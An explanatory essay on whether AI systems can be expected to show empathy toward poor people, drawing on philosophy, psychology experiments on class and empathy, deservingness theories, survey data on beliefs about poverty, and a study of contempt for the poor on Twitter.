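# Can AI systems be expected to show empathy toward the poor?

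## What does it mean to expect empathy of an AI system?

Empathy is the capacity to grasp, and often to share, what another person is going through. Whether machines can have anything like it is partly a philosophical question, but it also matters in practice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reports that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI systems in their daily lives. Someone short of money may ask such a system about an eviction notice. A landlord, a bank or a benefits office may also use one to assess her file.

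"Poor" covers people with low incomes, people without a home and people who depend on public benefits. These groups only partly overlap. A cleaner can work full time, claim no benefits and still run out of money before payday. A pensioner on benefits may have a secure flat, and a man in a shelter may have a job. People may also feel differently about each group, so someone who sympathises with the cleaner may have little patience with a person who lives on benefits.

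### Two senses of "expect"

A person who says "I expect AI systems to show empathy toward the poor" may be making a forecast or a demand. Basu (2023), in *The Ethics of Expectations*, a philosophical paper on what people do when they expect things of one another, illustrates the difference with two examples. A teacher can sensibly say that she expects her students to do the reading but doesn't believe they will, because she is holding them to a standard that applies even if they are likely to fall short of it. Nobody can sensibly say that they expect rain tomorrow but don't believe it will rain, because to expect rain is to predict it.

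Forecasts and demands also differ in what should change when the facts go against them. Basu borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a shopper fills his cart from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. If the detective's list doesn't match the cart, the detective must correct the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he put in the cart. Someone who forecasts that AI systems will treat poor people kindly is in the detective's position, and must change her mind if there is good evidence that they don't. Someone who demands kind treatment can keep the demand despite the same evidence, and fault the system or the people who built it.

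A demand is also more than a wish. Basu points out that students have no reason to care what their teacher happens to desire, so something else must give the teacher's expectation its force. Part of her answer is that doing the assigned reading would be good for the students. For some weightier expectations, such as those between parents and children, she points to dependence, since people rely on one another and feel let down when they no longer can. Neither answer applies directly to software. Empathy toward a poor person would be good for that person, not for the machine, and it is doubtful that a machine can take up a demand as a student can. Developers can, and so can the organisations that use the machine to deal with people who need something from them. A demand for empathy from AI is most easily understood as a demand on these developers and organisations.

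Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has set a standard for them in writing and acknowledged that they may not meet it. In January 2026 it published what it calls a constitution, a long statement of the values it wants the models to have. Its ideals include "genuine care for the interests of all relevant stakeholders", which would include poor people but does not single them out. Anthropic concedes in the same document that imperfect training may leave its models with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. It also said in its announcement that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution's ideals.

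It makes little sense to demand empathy of an AI system if no machine could show it. How much this limits the demand depends on which kind of empathy one has in mind.

### Cognitive empathy, affective empathy and compassion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* traces the English word to the psychologist Edward Titchener, who introduced it in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Many definitions followed, including a psychologist's 1969 definition so broad that pleasure at another person's misfortune would have counted as empathy. Most researchers now define empathy more narrowly, though not all in the same way.

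*Cognitive empathy* is working out what another person thinks or feels, by any means. Someone who knows that her neighbour has a diagnosis of depression and infers that he is probably sad has exercised cognitive empathy in this sense, even if she never imagines herself in his place. The encyclopedia's entry questions whether such an inference should be called empathy, since people usually associate empathy with knowing from the inside how things are for someone. This loose definition is still the easiest for a machine to meet, because it requires no feeling.

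Cognitive empathy requires no goodwill either. In *Against Empathy*, a talk on his book of the same name, Bloom (2016) calls it a form of intelligence that helps people who want to do good, but that con men and torturers can have too. A con man who phones a pensioner about a fictitious debt has to judge how frightened she is and how much more fright will make her read out her card number, and he may do so very accurately.

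*Affective empathy* is feeling something of what another person feels. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (Singer, 2025) gives four conditions for it. A person must be in an emotional state; the state must resemble someone else's; it must arise from observing or imagining the other person's state; and the person must know that the other's state is the source of their own. The last condition rules out emotional contagion, as when one newborn's crying sets off another's.

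*Compassion* is concern for another's suffering and a wish to relieve it, whether or not one shares the feeling. In Singer's shorthand, empathy is feeling *with* someone and compassion is feeling *for* them. *Measures of empathy and compassion*, a 2024 scoping review, reports a more demanding definition with five elements: recognising suffering, understanding that all human beings suffer, feeling for the person, tolerating the discomfort this brings, and being motivated to act.

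A nurse who changes the dressing on a bad burn can have compassion without affective empathy. She sees that it hurts, works slowly, stops when the patient asks and goes to find stronger pain relief. She does not feel the pain herself, and Bloom thinks this is better for the patient. In his view, the best medical professionals understand and care about their patients without feeling their pain. The patient's brother may feel the pain so sharply that he has to leave the room. Psychologists call his state personal or empathic distress. Someone else's suffering causes it, but it is focused on his own discomfort, and it tends to make people withdraw. *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice*, a randomised trial of app-based training, lists this distress as a presumed cause of the high burnout rates among health-care staff.

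Experiments support distinguishing between these capacities. Singer reports that in psychopathy the ability to understand other minds is intact, while the tendency to share feelings is reduced. Among people in general, her group found no significant correlation between the two abilities, so someone who strongly shares others' feelings is not necessarily good at understanding their minds. In a brain-imaging study she reviews, participants trained first in empathy and then in compassion, while a control group practised a memory technique. Participants watched emotional videos before and after training. Empathy training increased their negative feelings, and compassion training then returned those feelings to their starting level and increased positive ones.

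These findings are about adults who are capable of both concern and shared feeling and can exercise them separately. They leave open whether concern could have developed in someone who had never shared another person's feelings. A psychiatrist in Bloom's audience told him that in health care empathy leads to compassion. Other clinicians had made a stronger claim to him, that an experienced doctor may manage on detached concern but could not have developed it without empathy earlier in life. Bloom disagrees, saying that children of one to three already show plenty of kindness and concern, while empathy in the sense of shared feeling appears rather late and unreliably. The disagreement matters more for machines than for doctors, because the nurse who keeps her distance has been in pain before, and nobody has shown that a language model ever has. Her example proves that a person can be concerned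 without sharing a feeling at that moment, but it is weaker evidence that concern can exist in something that has never felt anything.

### How developers make a language model

Most of the systems that people now call empathic are language models, which learn to predict text and then to answer people. Developers do not write out the rules such a model follows. *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the model learns patterns from large amounts of data, and that when it makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, known as weights, to improve its performance. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of mostly human text. At the end of this stage it has no settled manner toward anyone, and could in principle continue a charity appeal or a tirade against benefit claimants. In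 the later stages, post-training, developers use ratings, examples and written principles to shape how the model answers. Anthropic's constitution is one such set of principles. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), the company uses it to generate example conversations and rankings of replies, which inform changes to the model. A model's attitudes to poverty can therefore come both from what people have written about the poor and from what developers and raters count as a good answer.

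### Speaking, deciding and being moved

Suppose a tenant asks for help with this month's rent, which is due on Friday and which she can't pay. In one version, her employer laid her off. In the other, her employer fired her for missing shifts because she was drinking. The sum, the deadline and the danger of losing her home are the same in both. Discussions of "empathic AI" conflate three questions: how a system speaks to her, how it decides about her, and what, if anything, motivates it.

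She might first meet the system as a chatbot. Empathy here means expressing understanding and care in words, whatever lies behind them. In a good reply, the chatbot would acknowledge that she is frightened, ask whether the landlord has sent a formal notice, and tell her where she can apply for emergency help and what papers to bring, all without talking down to her. None of that should change in the version with the drinking. If she brings the drinking up, the chatbot can offer help with it too, but it should not lecture her first or withhold the advice about rent until she promises to stop.

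Much of the research on AI empathy concerns how systems talk to people. In the first experiment of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), for instance, participants imagined themselves in distressing situations, chose whether to read a reply from a human or an AI system, and then rated whether the reply made them feel comforted, cared for and validated. Such ratings are reasonable evidence about how a system speaks, but they don't show whether the same model would recommend rejecting the same person's application for money an hour later.

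The tenant might also encounter an AI system through a decision about her, for example if a charity uses a language model to score applications to its hardship fund. She may never read a word the model produces, so its tone doesn't matter here. Empathy in the decision would mean getting her situation right and giving it proper weight. She may have left a letter unanswered because she was staying with her sister, not because she didn't care, and losing her home is as bad for her as it would be for anyone else. People disagree about how far a person in need merits help, and so about whether her drinking should lower her place in the queue. An empathic assessor could take either view, but could not treat the drinking as the only fact in the file.

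Shared feeling would be a doubtful guide here even if a machine had it. Bloom describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson about a dying girl, Sheri Summers, who is low on the list for a treatment that would ease her pain. Other children have waited longer or need the treatment more. Most people said no when asked whether, as hospital administrators, they would move her to the top. When people were first asked to imagine how she felt, their answers shifted toward moving her up, at the expense of children they had not been asked to imagine. A system that responded this way to whichever tenant it was reading about would be unfair to others in the queue for a hardship fund. For decisions, it is therefore more sensible to demand accurate understanding and concern for every applicant.

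The remaining question is whether any feeling or motive lies behind the system's words and scores. A human caseworker who reads the file may feel a pang and want the tenant to keep her home, and so make one more call after the office has closed. Wenger and colleagues hold that AI has no emotional experience with which to share anyone's feelings and no genuine motive to relieve suffering, so they call its expressions of empathy "fake". They also cite researchers who find the contrast between fake and true empathy unhelpful and would rather ask whether the recipient feels cared for. Whether empathy requires feeling at all is in dispute. In the tenant's case, one would want to know whether the prospect of her losing her home affects what the system does, and whether that effect shrinks once drinking is mentioned.

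This question matters even to readers with no interest in the inner life of machines, because motives help predict conduct in cases nobody planned for. The caseworker who wants the tenant housed will notice that the form has no box for the most important fact, and will write it in the margin. A model that has only learned what sympathetic replies look like may or may not do the same, and its manner in ordinary conversations is poor evidence either way. A kind manner also doesn't guarantee a kind result. A chatbot can express sympathy to the tenant while a scoring system built on the same model ranks her last, and an official can approve her rent payment in a curt letter.

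## How far does human empathy reach across class lines?

Before we fault an AI system for caring too little about the poor, it helps to know how much people usually care about those poorer than themselves. A caseworker who makes one more call for a tenant in debt after the office has closed sets a high standard, because many caseworkers would go home. Whether they stay may depend on who the tenant is and how she came to owe the money.

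### Hume and Smith on sympathy and rank

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume used "sympathy" for roughly what psychologists now call affective empathy. In his account, an observer sees the signs of an emotion and forms an idea of it, which becomes so lively that it turns into the emotion itself. This happens more readily when the other person is nearby or resembles the observer, so people sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with compatriots than with foreigners. Hume thought people could correct for this in their moral judgements by taking a "steady and general" point of view, but he admitted that their feelings do not always change to match.

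Hume also asked why people esteem the rich and despise the poor, and he again explained it largely by sympathy. In his account, a visitor to a fine house shares a little of the owner's pleasure, and a visitor to a hovel shares a little of the occupant's discomfort. He thought this faint discomfort only makes the poor person disagreeable to us, and that it takes great misery, or a vivid description of it, to turn contempt into pity. If he was right, a tenant one month behind on her rent may get less sympathy than a man asleep in a doorway.

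Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) explains why sorrow gets less sympathy than joy. Misfortune drags a person far below the ordinary human state, while good fortune lifts him only a little above it, so an onlooker's feelings must change much more to share a sorrow. Sharing sorrow is also unpleasant, and when the sufferer isn't watching, we try to suppress it for our own sake. The rich man enjoys being looked at because he expects others to share his pleasure, while the poor man hides his poverty and "goes out and comes in unheeded" even in a crowd. People who can't avoid seeing him resent the sight. Yet Smith thought a calamity excites ten times more compassion when it befalls someone of high rank.

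Smith called this disposition to admire the rich and neglect the poor the "most universal cause of the corruption of our moral sentiments", though he also thought it necessary for social order. He was describing what he saw around him, and his "ten times" is a figure of speech. Psychologists have since tested parts of his description, with mixed results.

### Rival teams, photographs and pay cuts

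Intergroup empathy bias is the tendency to feel more for members of one's own group than for outsiders. In the five experiments of *Their pain gives us pleasure*, the psychologist Mina Cikara and her colleagues produced this bias between competing teams that meant nothing outside the study. They asked participants how they felt about small pieces of good and bad luck unrelated to the contest. Participants felt less for members of the rival team, and even took some pleasure in their mishaps. Comparison with people on neither team suggested that the bias came more from hostility toward rivals than from special warmth toward teammates. The bias remained when participants were told that the rivals had fallen behind, but it shrank when the teams were made to look less like tight-knit units.

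A taxpayer who believes that benefits come out of her wages may well see claimants as rivals. Although poor people are not a team in a laboratory game, these experiments suggest that she could then be pleased by a claimant's bad luck. They also suggest that a difference in income need not produce hostility when people don't see themselves as competing.

Harris and Fiske (2006), in *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low*, tested whether people respond to a homeless man less as a person than as a thing. They started from a theory that people judge social groups by warmth (does this group mean well?) and competence (can it do what it intends?). According to the theory, people pity the elderly, whom they see as warm but not competent, and envy the rich, whom they see as competent but not warm. It predicts disgust toward homeless people and drug addicts, who are seen as low in both.

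Harris and Fiske scanned the brains of ten Princeton undergraduates as they looked at 48 photographs of people from eight social groups and chose whether each one made them feel pride, envy, pity or disgust. Photographs of every group except homeless people and addicts significantly increased activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that becomes active when people think about people. Photographs of homeless people and addicts were accompanied by activity in regions linked to disgust and fear. Harris and Fiske took this as evidence that people may perceive such groups as less than human.

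A brain scan is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. It requires inferring from low activity in a brain region that a thought is absent, and Harris and Fiske themselves note that this region is not involved only in thinking about people. The region was also not entirely inactive. In the part of it that responded to all the other groups, photographs of homeless people and addicts had a smaller effect, .30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with .41 to .50 for the rest. With ten participants, a real response of that size can easily miss the threshold for significance. The students also chose disgust in only 64 per cent of their ratings of these photographs, so many of them felt something else. Nobody asked them whether a homeless man can suffer or should get help.

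The response also depends on what the observer is doing. In *Social groups that elicit disgust are differentially processed in mPFC*, Harris and Fiske again found the weaker response to such groups, but this time they had students guess either the age of the person in each photograph or what food that person liked. The region became more active again when students guessed about food, which suggests that they were still able to see a homeless man as a person.

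Asking people directly is a better way to study dehumanisation. Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues (2018) had participants rate ten groups, including Europeans, Muslims and rats, on blatant dehumanisation and separately on dislike. Brain activity differed between the two ratings, which suggests that calling a group less than human is more than a way of expressing strong dislike. Dehumanisation may well be real, but the 2006 photograph study doesn't establish that it is the usual response to a homeless person.

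Most poor people have homes, and many have jobs. Lucas and Kteily (2018), in *(Anti-)Egalitarianism Differentially Predicts Empathy for Members of Advantaged Versus Disadvantaged Groups*, compared reactions to victims of different social status. More than 3,000 people took part in the experiments, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Empathy Do You Feel When Powerful People Suffer?* (2018). They first answered questions about whether some groups belong at the top and others at the bottom. Then they read about a misfortune, such as a 10 per cent pay cut, that happened to either a factory worker earning $40,000 a year or an executive earning $400,000.

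On average, participants felt more sympathy for the worker than for the executive, the opposite of what Smith would have predicted. Egalitarians felt a lot of sympathy for the worker and little for the executive, while anti-egalitarians felt a moderate amount for both.

Egalitarians and anti-egalitarians differed partly because they saw different amounts of harm. Both thought a cut of 8 to 10 per cent would meaningfully hurt the worker. For the executive, anti-egalitarians put the figure at about 20 per cent and egalitarians at a third. They may simply have made different estimates of how far his savings would protect him. But egalitarians also felt less for the executive than anti-egalitarians did when he missed a flight and with it his son's birthday, although the gap was smaller. Money does not make a missed birthday less sad, so people's views about hierarchy seem to affect how they see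 the suffering itself.

People passing a stranger on the street have only a second or two to judge him, and little to go on but his clothes. In *The influence of signs of social class on compassionate responses*, Callaghan, Delgadillo and Kraus (2022) had a man ask passers-by in New York and Chicago for money to help the homeless. His clothes signalled higher social class on some days and lower class on others. The 4,536 pedestrians who walked past gave 2.55 times as much when he was dressed as higher class. In a follow-up, 504 people who saw pictures of him rated the better-dressed version as more competent, more trustworthy, more like themselves and more human.

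Smith looks right after all here, though some pedestrians may have taken the man for a charity collector, and it is not callous to trust a well-dressed collector to pass the money on. Callaghan and colleagues concede that they can't tell how donors saw him. They also cite research in which people gave more to those with less, often online or where nobody was visibly suffering. They suggest that people who can deliberate follow the principle that help should go to whoever needs it most, while people who must react at once rely on impressions of trustworthiness and similarity.

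### Are richer people less compassionate?

The observer's own class may matter too. Around 2010 the psychologists Paul Piff, Michael Kraus, Jennifer Stellar and Dacher Keltner, in various combinations, argued that richer people are less attuned to others and less inclined to help. They reasoned, plausibly, that people who can't pay for a plumber or a childminder rely on neighbours and relatives, and so have reason to notice how others are doing.

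Early studies measured compassion, cognitive empathy and helping. *Class and compassion*, by Stellar, Manzo and colleagues, reported more compassion among lower-class participants. According to Scientific American's *How Wealth Reduces Compassion*, less affluent people agreed more often with statements such as "I often notice people who need help", even after the researchers controlled for gender, ethnicity and spiritual beliefs. Their heart rates also slowed more during videos of suffering, a response that tends to accompany compassion. Kraus and colleagues tested cognitive empathy in the three studies of *Social Class, Contextualism, and Empathic Accuracy*. Lower-class participants scored higher on a test of reading emotions, judged a conversation partner's feelings more accurately, and inferred more from photographs of eyes. Piff and colleagues reported that lower-class people also helped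 more.

The claim that higher-class people help less has held up worst. In *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015) looked at several kinds of helpful behaviour in several countries and "under no condition" found that higher-class people helped less. In *Social class and prosociality*, Wu and colleagues (2025) pooled 471 studies of more than 2.3 million people in 60 societies and found that higher-class people were slightly more helpful. The correlation was .065, so class would account for less than half of one per cent of the variation in how much people help. It shrank to .016 when the help was private, so some of the extra generosity of the better off may be for show.

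An average so close to zero could conceal opposite effects. Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke reanalysed part of the same data in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior* (2026), separating help given face to face from help given at a distance. The correlation was .12 for help at a distance that cost money, such as a donation. For help given face to face it was .02, whether or not money was involved, and neither figure differed reliably from zero. Stark and colleagues believe that poorer people feel more obliged to help someone in front of them but have less to help with, and that these influences roughly cancel out. That fits the figures, but their theory also implies that poorer people should help more when the help is personal and costs no money, and in the pooled studies they did not.

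Results on compassion itself are more mixed. *The relationship of socioeconomic status in childhood and adulthood with compassion* (Saarinen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) used data from a Finnish study that had followed its participants since 1980. Adults with higher status did not become less compassionate over the next decade. More compassionate people went on to reach higher status, and those from better-off families were more compassionate between the ages of 30 and 40, though not before or after. However, participants rated their own compassion, and the rich may overrate theirs. *Social class affects neural empathic responses* found that higher-status people rated themselves as more empathic but their brains responded less to others' pain, although the caution about reading minds from scans applies here too.

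Later preregistered studies have mostly found that people who *feel* low on the social ladder are better at reading emotions. When researchers measured class by income, education or occupation, they found either no difference or an advantage for the better off.

So the general claim that wealth makes people uncaring does not hold up. It may still be true that people who feel low in rank pay closer attention to others, and that poorer people close much of the gap in giving when they meet the person in need face to face. Most of this research also ignores who receives the help, so someone who gives to an opera house and someone who pays a stranger's rent would both count as donors. The high salaries of people who build AI systems are therefore weak evidence that they care little about the poor. How they see a particular poor person, and whether they blame her for her poverty, probably matters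 more.

### Who deserves help

Callaghan and colleagues summarise theories in which compassion depends on deservingness, the judgement of how far a person in need merits help. According to these theories, people help those who seem to be genuinely suffering through no fault of their own and who would probably help others in turn. The evolutionary rationale is that communities get the most out of mutual aid if their members avoid cheats who feign distress or squander what they receive.

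The American psychologist Bernard Weiner argued that when something goes wrong for a person, onlookers look for the cause and ask whether she could have controlled it. They feel sympathy and want to help if she couldn't, but hold her responsible, feel angry and withhold help if she could. In a 1980 study, Weiner asked participants to imagine a man collapsing on the subway. They were angrier and less willing to help when he was drunk than when he was ill.

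Weiner's theory predicts sympathy for the tenant if her employer lays her off, because the cause is outside her control, and irritation if he fires her for missing shifts due to drinking. The prediction changes again if the onlooker learns that she is dependent on alcohol and began drinking after her son died. In *An Attributional Analysis of Reactions to Stigmas* (1988), Weiner, Perry and Magnusson found that changing the account of a condition's cause could change reactions to it. Whoever summarizes a case therefore has a good deal of power over how its reader feels.

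People consider more than the cause of someone's poverty when they judge whether that person should receive support. In *Who Should Get What, and Why?* (2000), the Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot set out five criteria the public uses, now known as CARIN after their initials.

*Control* is Weiner's question of whether a person is responsible for her own trouble. It counts against the tenant who drank and in favour of the one who was laid off. In Van Oorschot's Dutch survey data, control mattered most, though societies differ in how readily they blame poor people for their poverty.

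*Attitude* concerns how she behaves toward those who help her. She does well if she thanks the caseworker and brings the right papers, and badly if she is sullen because this is the fourth office she has tried, a reason that may never come up.

*Reciprocity* is what she has given or might yet give in return. Ten years of taxes and rent paid on time would help her, as would caring for an elderly father, if people count that as giving.

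*Identity* is whether the people judging a poor person see her as one of their own. A tenant who grew up on the same street as the members of the charity's committee has an advantage over a recent immigrant with the same debts, which fits Hume's view that we sympathize more with people who are close to us or like us.

*Need* is how badly off she is. It is the same in both versions of her story, because in each she will lose her home without the money.

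These criteria are separate in theory, but in practice one fact can affect judgements on several of them. The tenant's drinking bears directly on control. But a committee may also take her missed shifts as a failure to do her share, read her embarrassment as a bad attitude, and find it harder to imagine her as a neighbour. Her drinking would then count against her four times, though her need had not changed. A person can therefore feel little for the tenant and sincerely believe that he is only being fair. Judgements of deservingness can still be legitimate, since a hardship fund that can't help everyone must choose somehow.

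### A fixed capacity or a choice?

The psychologist Jamil Zaki argued in *Empathy: A Motivated Account* (2014) that people often approach or avoid empathy according to what they expect from it. Empathy can hurt, create an obligation to give money or time, or be a handicap in a competition, but it can also bring closeness and a good reputation. People who want to avoid feeling it for a beggar can take another street, look away, or tell themselves that he prefers his life as it is. Personality questionnaires treat empathy as a trait that some people have more of than others, but a man who walks past a beggar may have the trait and be avoiding the feeling. Smith's fortunate and proud were avoiding empathy when they turned away their eyes.

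*Empathy Avoidance* (Shaw, Batson and Todd, 1994) reports such avoidance toward a homeless man. Students chose between a more and a less moving version of his appeal. Those who knew they would be asked to help him, and that helping would take a lot of their time, were less likely to choose the more moving one. They seem to have foreseen that it would make them feel something and that the feeling would lead them to give up their time.

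Effort alone can be enough to make people avoid empathy. In *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019), Daryl Cameron and his colleagues repeatedly asked participants to choose between two decks of pictures. With one deck, participants had to describe the person shown, and with the other, they had to feel what that person felt. They tended to avoid the empathy deck, which they found more demanding, even though nobody asked them for money or help. They chose it more often after the researchers told them they were good at it. This suggests that people feel less empathy than they could, though preferring the easier of two laboratory tasks is not quite the same as being indifferent to a neighbour.

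The same gap appears with the groups people like least. According to *Are observers differentially motivated to empathize with stigmatized targets?*, earlier research finds that people do not spontaneously empathise with groups they see as neither warm nor competent, but can when someone requires it. Lucas and Kteily's results are also evidence against a fixed capacity for empathy. The people who felt less for the factory worker felt more for the executive, which a general shortage of empathy can't explain. People do differ in how readily they feel for others, as psychopathy shows, but for most people motive seems to play a large part in whom they empathise with.

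Contact between groups appears to widen empathy. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined more than 500 studies and found that contact usually goes with less prejudice. *Revisiting the Contact Hypothesis* (Lee, Farrell and Link, 2004) used a survey of Americans and found that people with more exposure to homelessness, including those who merely saw homeless people around, tended to view them more favourably. Sympathetic people may seek out some kinds of contact, which would exaggerate its apparent effect, but this is less likely to explain the result for merely seeing homeless people, since few people set out to do that.

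Imagination exercises have a less certain record. In *Empathy and Attitudes* (1997), Batson and colleagues had participants listen to an interview with a homeless man. Those who tried to imagine his feelings had better attitudes toward homeless people in general afterward than those who tried to stay objective. But in experiments of this type, much of the difference comes from the instruction to stay objective, which lowers concern. The instruction to imagine adds little to what people feel without instructions. This is encouraging about how people ordinarily respond to a single sufferer whose story they hear, but less encouraging about the exercise. Longer training can do more, as the compassion training in Singer's review did for people watching distressing videos. However, watching a video requires no sacrifice, and Shaw, Batson and Todd's students were trying to avoid having to make one.

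One line of research did put play money at stake and looked specifically at high earners. In the original 2013 study, high-income participants who had empathised with a disadvantaged member of a group took less from that member for the benefit of the others. *Two replications of an investigation on empathy and utilitarian judgement* (Babcock, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports two repeats of the study, with larger samples and plans registered in advance. The first found no such effect, and the second found a pattern like the original.

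## What do human cultures say about the poor, and how much of it do models learn?

The people in these experiments grew up with their ideas about who deserves help, and the same ideas appear in the books, newspapers and websites from which language models learn. Two of these ideas recur in many cultures: that people who have enough must help those who don't, and that many of the poor have only themselves to blame.

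### A duty to help

Islam makes giving to the poor compulsory. Muslims whose savings exceed a threshold owe zakat, usually 2.5 per cent of those savings each year, and the Qur'an (9:60) lists eight kinds of recipient, starting with the poor and the needy. The list also includes people in debt, though many classical jurists excluded those who had borrowed for a sinful purpose and not repented. The Confucian philosopher Mencius praised King Wen for giving priority to widowers, widows, orphans and childless old people, because they had nobody to turn to. In a Buddhist discourse, the *Cakkavatti-Sīhanāda Sutta*, a king's failure to give to the destitute leads to poverty, then theft, then killing.

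Catholics speak of a "preferential option for the poor". Pope Leo XIV (2025), in *Dilexi Te*, an exhortation that his predecessor Francis began, traces the phrase to Latin America, specifically to an assembly of bishops at Puebla. He writes that God has a special place in his heart for people who suffer discrimination and oppression, and that the Church must side with the weakest, though this preference excludes nobody. He also cites the instruction in Exodus to help even an enemy's donkey lying under its load, and concludes that anyone in need deserves assistance. On this view, need is the only one of the five CARIN criteria that matters.

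Leo also argues against blaming the poor, but he has to repeat the accusation to do so, and a reader who had never met the idea that the poor are lazy could learn it from his text. He rejects a "specious view of meritocracy" on which only the successful are deserving, and says that poverty is not a choice for most poor people. He grants that some do not want to work, and he complains that even Christians have ridiculed charitable work.

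### Laziness or injustice?

How many people hold that idea depends on the country and on the question. In the 2014 Eurobarometer, a survey of European Union members, people had to pick one of four reasons why some people live in poverty. *When Explanations for Poverty Help Explain Social Policy Preferences* (Marquis and Rosset, 2021) gives the averages for 27 countries. Injustice in society came first with 49.0 per cent, followed by "an inevitable part of progress" (14.9), laziness and lack of willpower (14.3) and bad luck (14.0). Britain and Denmark stood out because more than 40 per cent of people there chose laziness or bad luck, the two answers that place the cause in the individual. *Popular Beliefs about the Reasons for Poverty in the Czech Republic* (Pakosta and Rabušic), which used a different set of surveys from 1991 to 2008, found that Czechs blamed the poor more than any other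 Europeans did.

Chinese respondents have been harsher. In *Poor and Lazy*, Xu, Walker and Yang cite a round of the World Values Survey in which almost six in ten of them called laziness the main cause of poverty, a share exceeded only in the United States, the Philippines and Puerto Rico. But when they surveyed 2,449 middle-class Chinese online in 2019, most chose laziness only when the sole alternative was unfairness. On a longer list, "modern progress" was the favoured answer. This was a convenience sample, so its percentages are weak evidence about China as a whole, but the same people answered both versions of the question.

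Fewer people point to individual effort when asked about inequality than when asked about poverty. Pew Research Center (2014) asked people in 44 countries for the main reason for the gap between rich and poor. In Nicaragua, 31 per cent answered that some people work harder than others, the highest share of any country surveyed. Mic's *New Data Shows Americans Still Believe the Biggest Myth About Inequality* gives 24 per cent for both the United States and Britain, and The Durango Herald gives 10 per cent for Germany, 7 for Israel and 3 for Italy.

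Americans have also given answers that are hard to reconcile. In January 2020, only 26 per cent told Pew Research Center (2020) that people are poor because they have not worked as hard as others, while 71 per cent, Courthouse News reported, said the poor have faced more obstacles. Five years later, the Tribune Chronicle's *Most adults think individual choices keep people in poverty, poll finds* (2025) reported on a national poll in which most adults saw personal choices as a major factor. Opinion may have moved, but someone can also consistently believe that a man grew up disadvantaged and then made his situation worse. Bruce Meyer, a professor who helped design the poll, thought people were "a little conflicted".

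These beliefs have some bearing on what people want governments to do. Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote (2001) calculated that subsidies and transfers to households made up almost twice the share of the economy in Europe that they did in the United States. Other scholars have used their work to argue that different beliefs about the poor partly explain the gap. Marquis and Rosset found that Europeans who blamed poverty on injustice wanted the state to take more responsibility for people's welfare than those who blamed it on laziness, but the difference disappeared when the question mentioned higher taxes.

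In the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars, players decided whom a car with failed brakes should kill. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and his colleagues analysed about 40 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. On average, players preferred to spare people of higher status, such as executives, over people of lower status, such as the homeless, and this preference was stronger in countries with greater economic inequality. We can't tell from this correlation whether living with inequality leads people to value the poor less, or whether some third factor produces both. The players were also volunteers, many of them young, male and educated, and the game had no option to treat everyone equally. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later offered people that option, most chose it.

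### Aporophobia on Twitter

The philosopher Adela Cortina coined the word *aporophobia* in the 1990s for rejection, aversion, fear and contempt toward the poor because they are poor. Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues (*Tackling Social Bias against the Poor*, 2025) looked for it on Twitter and produced DRAX, a set of 1,816 labelled English tweets.

They started with tweets from August to November 2022 that contained terms such as "the poor", "homeless" or "welfare recipients". Only a small percentage of such tweets express contempt, so a random sample would have cost the annotators a lot of reading for few examples. Instead, the researchers hid the search terms and had software group 600,000 of the tweets into 142 topics according to their other words. They then picked the 15 topics most relevant to aporophobia, including crime, drug abuse, blame, and immigrants and refugees. From each topic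 they drew tweets at random, as evenly as they could across six regional groups and three months. Two people independently read each tweet and gave it one of three labels:

- *Direct*, if the writer expressed an aporophobic view of their own, as in the example "poor people tend to abuse alcohol".
- *Reporting*, if the writer stated or criticised the aporophobic views or acts of others. This includes denials such as "most poor people aren't violent", which still bring the stereotype to mind.
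- *None*, for everything else.

The annotators gave the same label to 71 per cent of the tweets. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.57 out of a maximum of 1. This is moderate agreement, which is not surprising for short messages without context. The annotators then discussed their disagreements and dropped 13 unclear tweets. Of the remaining tweets, 29 per cent were labelled "direct", 40 per cent "reporting" and 32 per cent "none".

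The researchers chose topics where contempt for the poor was likely, so the 29 per cent figure is not an estimate of how common contempt is in everything people say about the poor.

The regional differences need the same caution. About 35 per cent of the North American tweets were direct, compared with 25 per cent of those from Africa and Oceania and 18 per cent of those from South Asia, while European tweets had the largest share of reporting. Each region had only 202 to 377 tweets, the mix of topics varied, and one English-speaking country usually dominated. People who tweet in English from South Asia are also not representative of its population. Curto and colleagues wonder whether the American belief in meritocracy explains the North American figure, but they leave the question to future research.

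DRAX is more useful as evidence of how closely contempt for the poor and criticism of that contempt resemble each other in writing. The researchers tested whether software could tell them apart. The best model they trained, RoBERTa, scored 64 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, and GPT-4o, given a few examples, scored 63. RoBERTa gave an aporophobia label to more than half of the harmless tweets. It also labelled as direct contempt a tweet complaining that people wrongly assume the homeless to be drug addicts. Newer models may well do better, but a developer who used a filter like this to remove contempt for the poor from training text would also remove some of the writing that defends them, and would miss contempt expressed in a formal tone, which RoBERTa tended to classify as reporting.

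### Who writes about poverty?

Almost everything in DRAX is about poor people, but they probably wrote little of it, because the researchers searched for phrases like "welfare recipients" and "the underprivileged", which people seldom use to describe themselves. A woman who tweets that her rent has gone up again and she has stopped buying fruit is writing about poverty, but her tweet contains none of the search terms.

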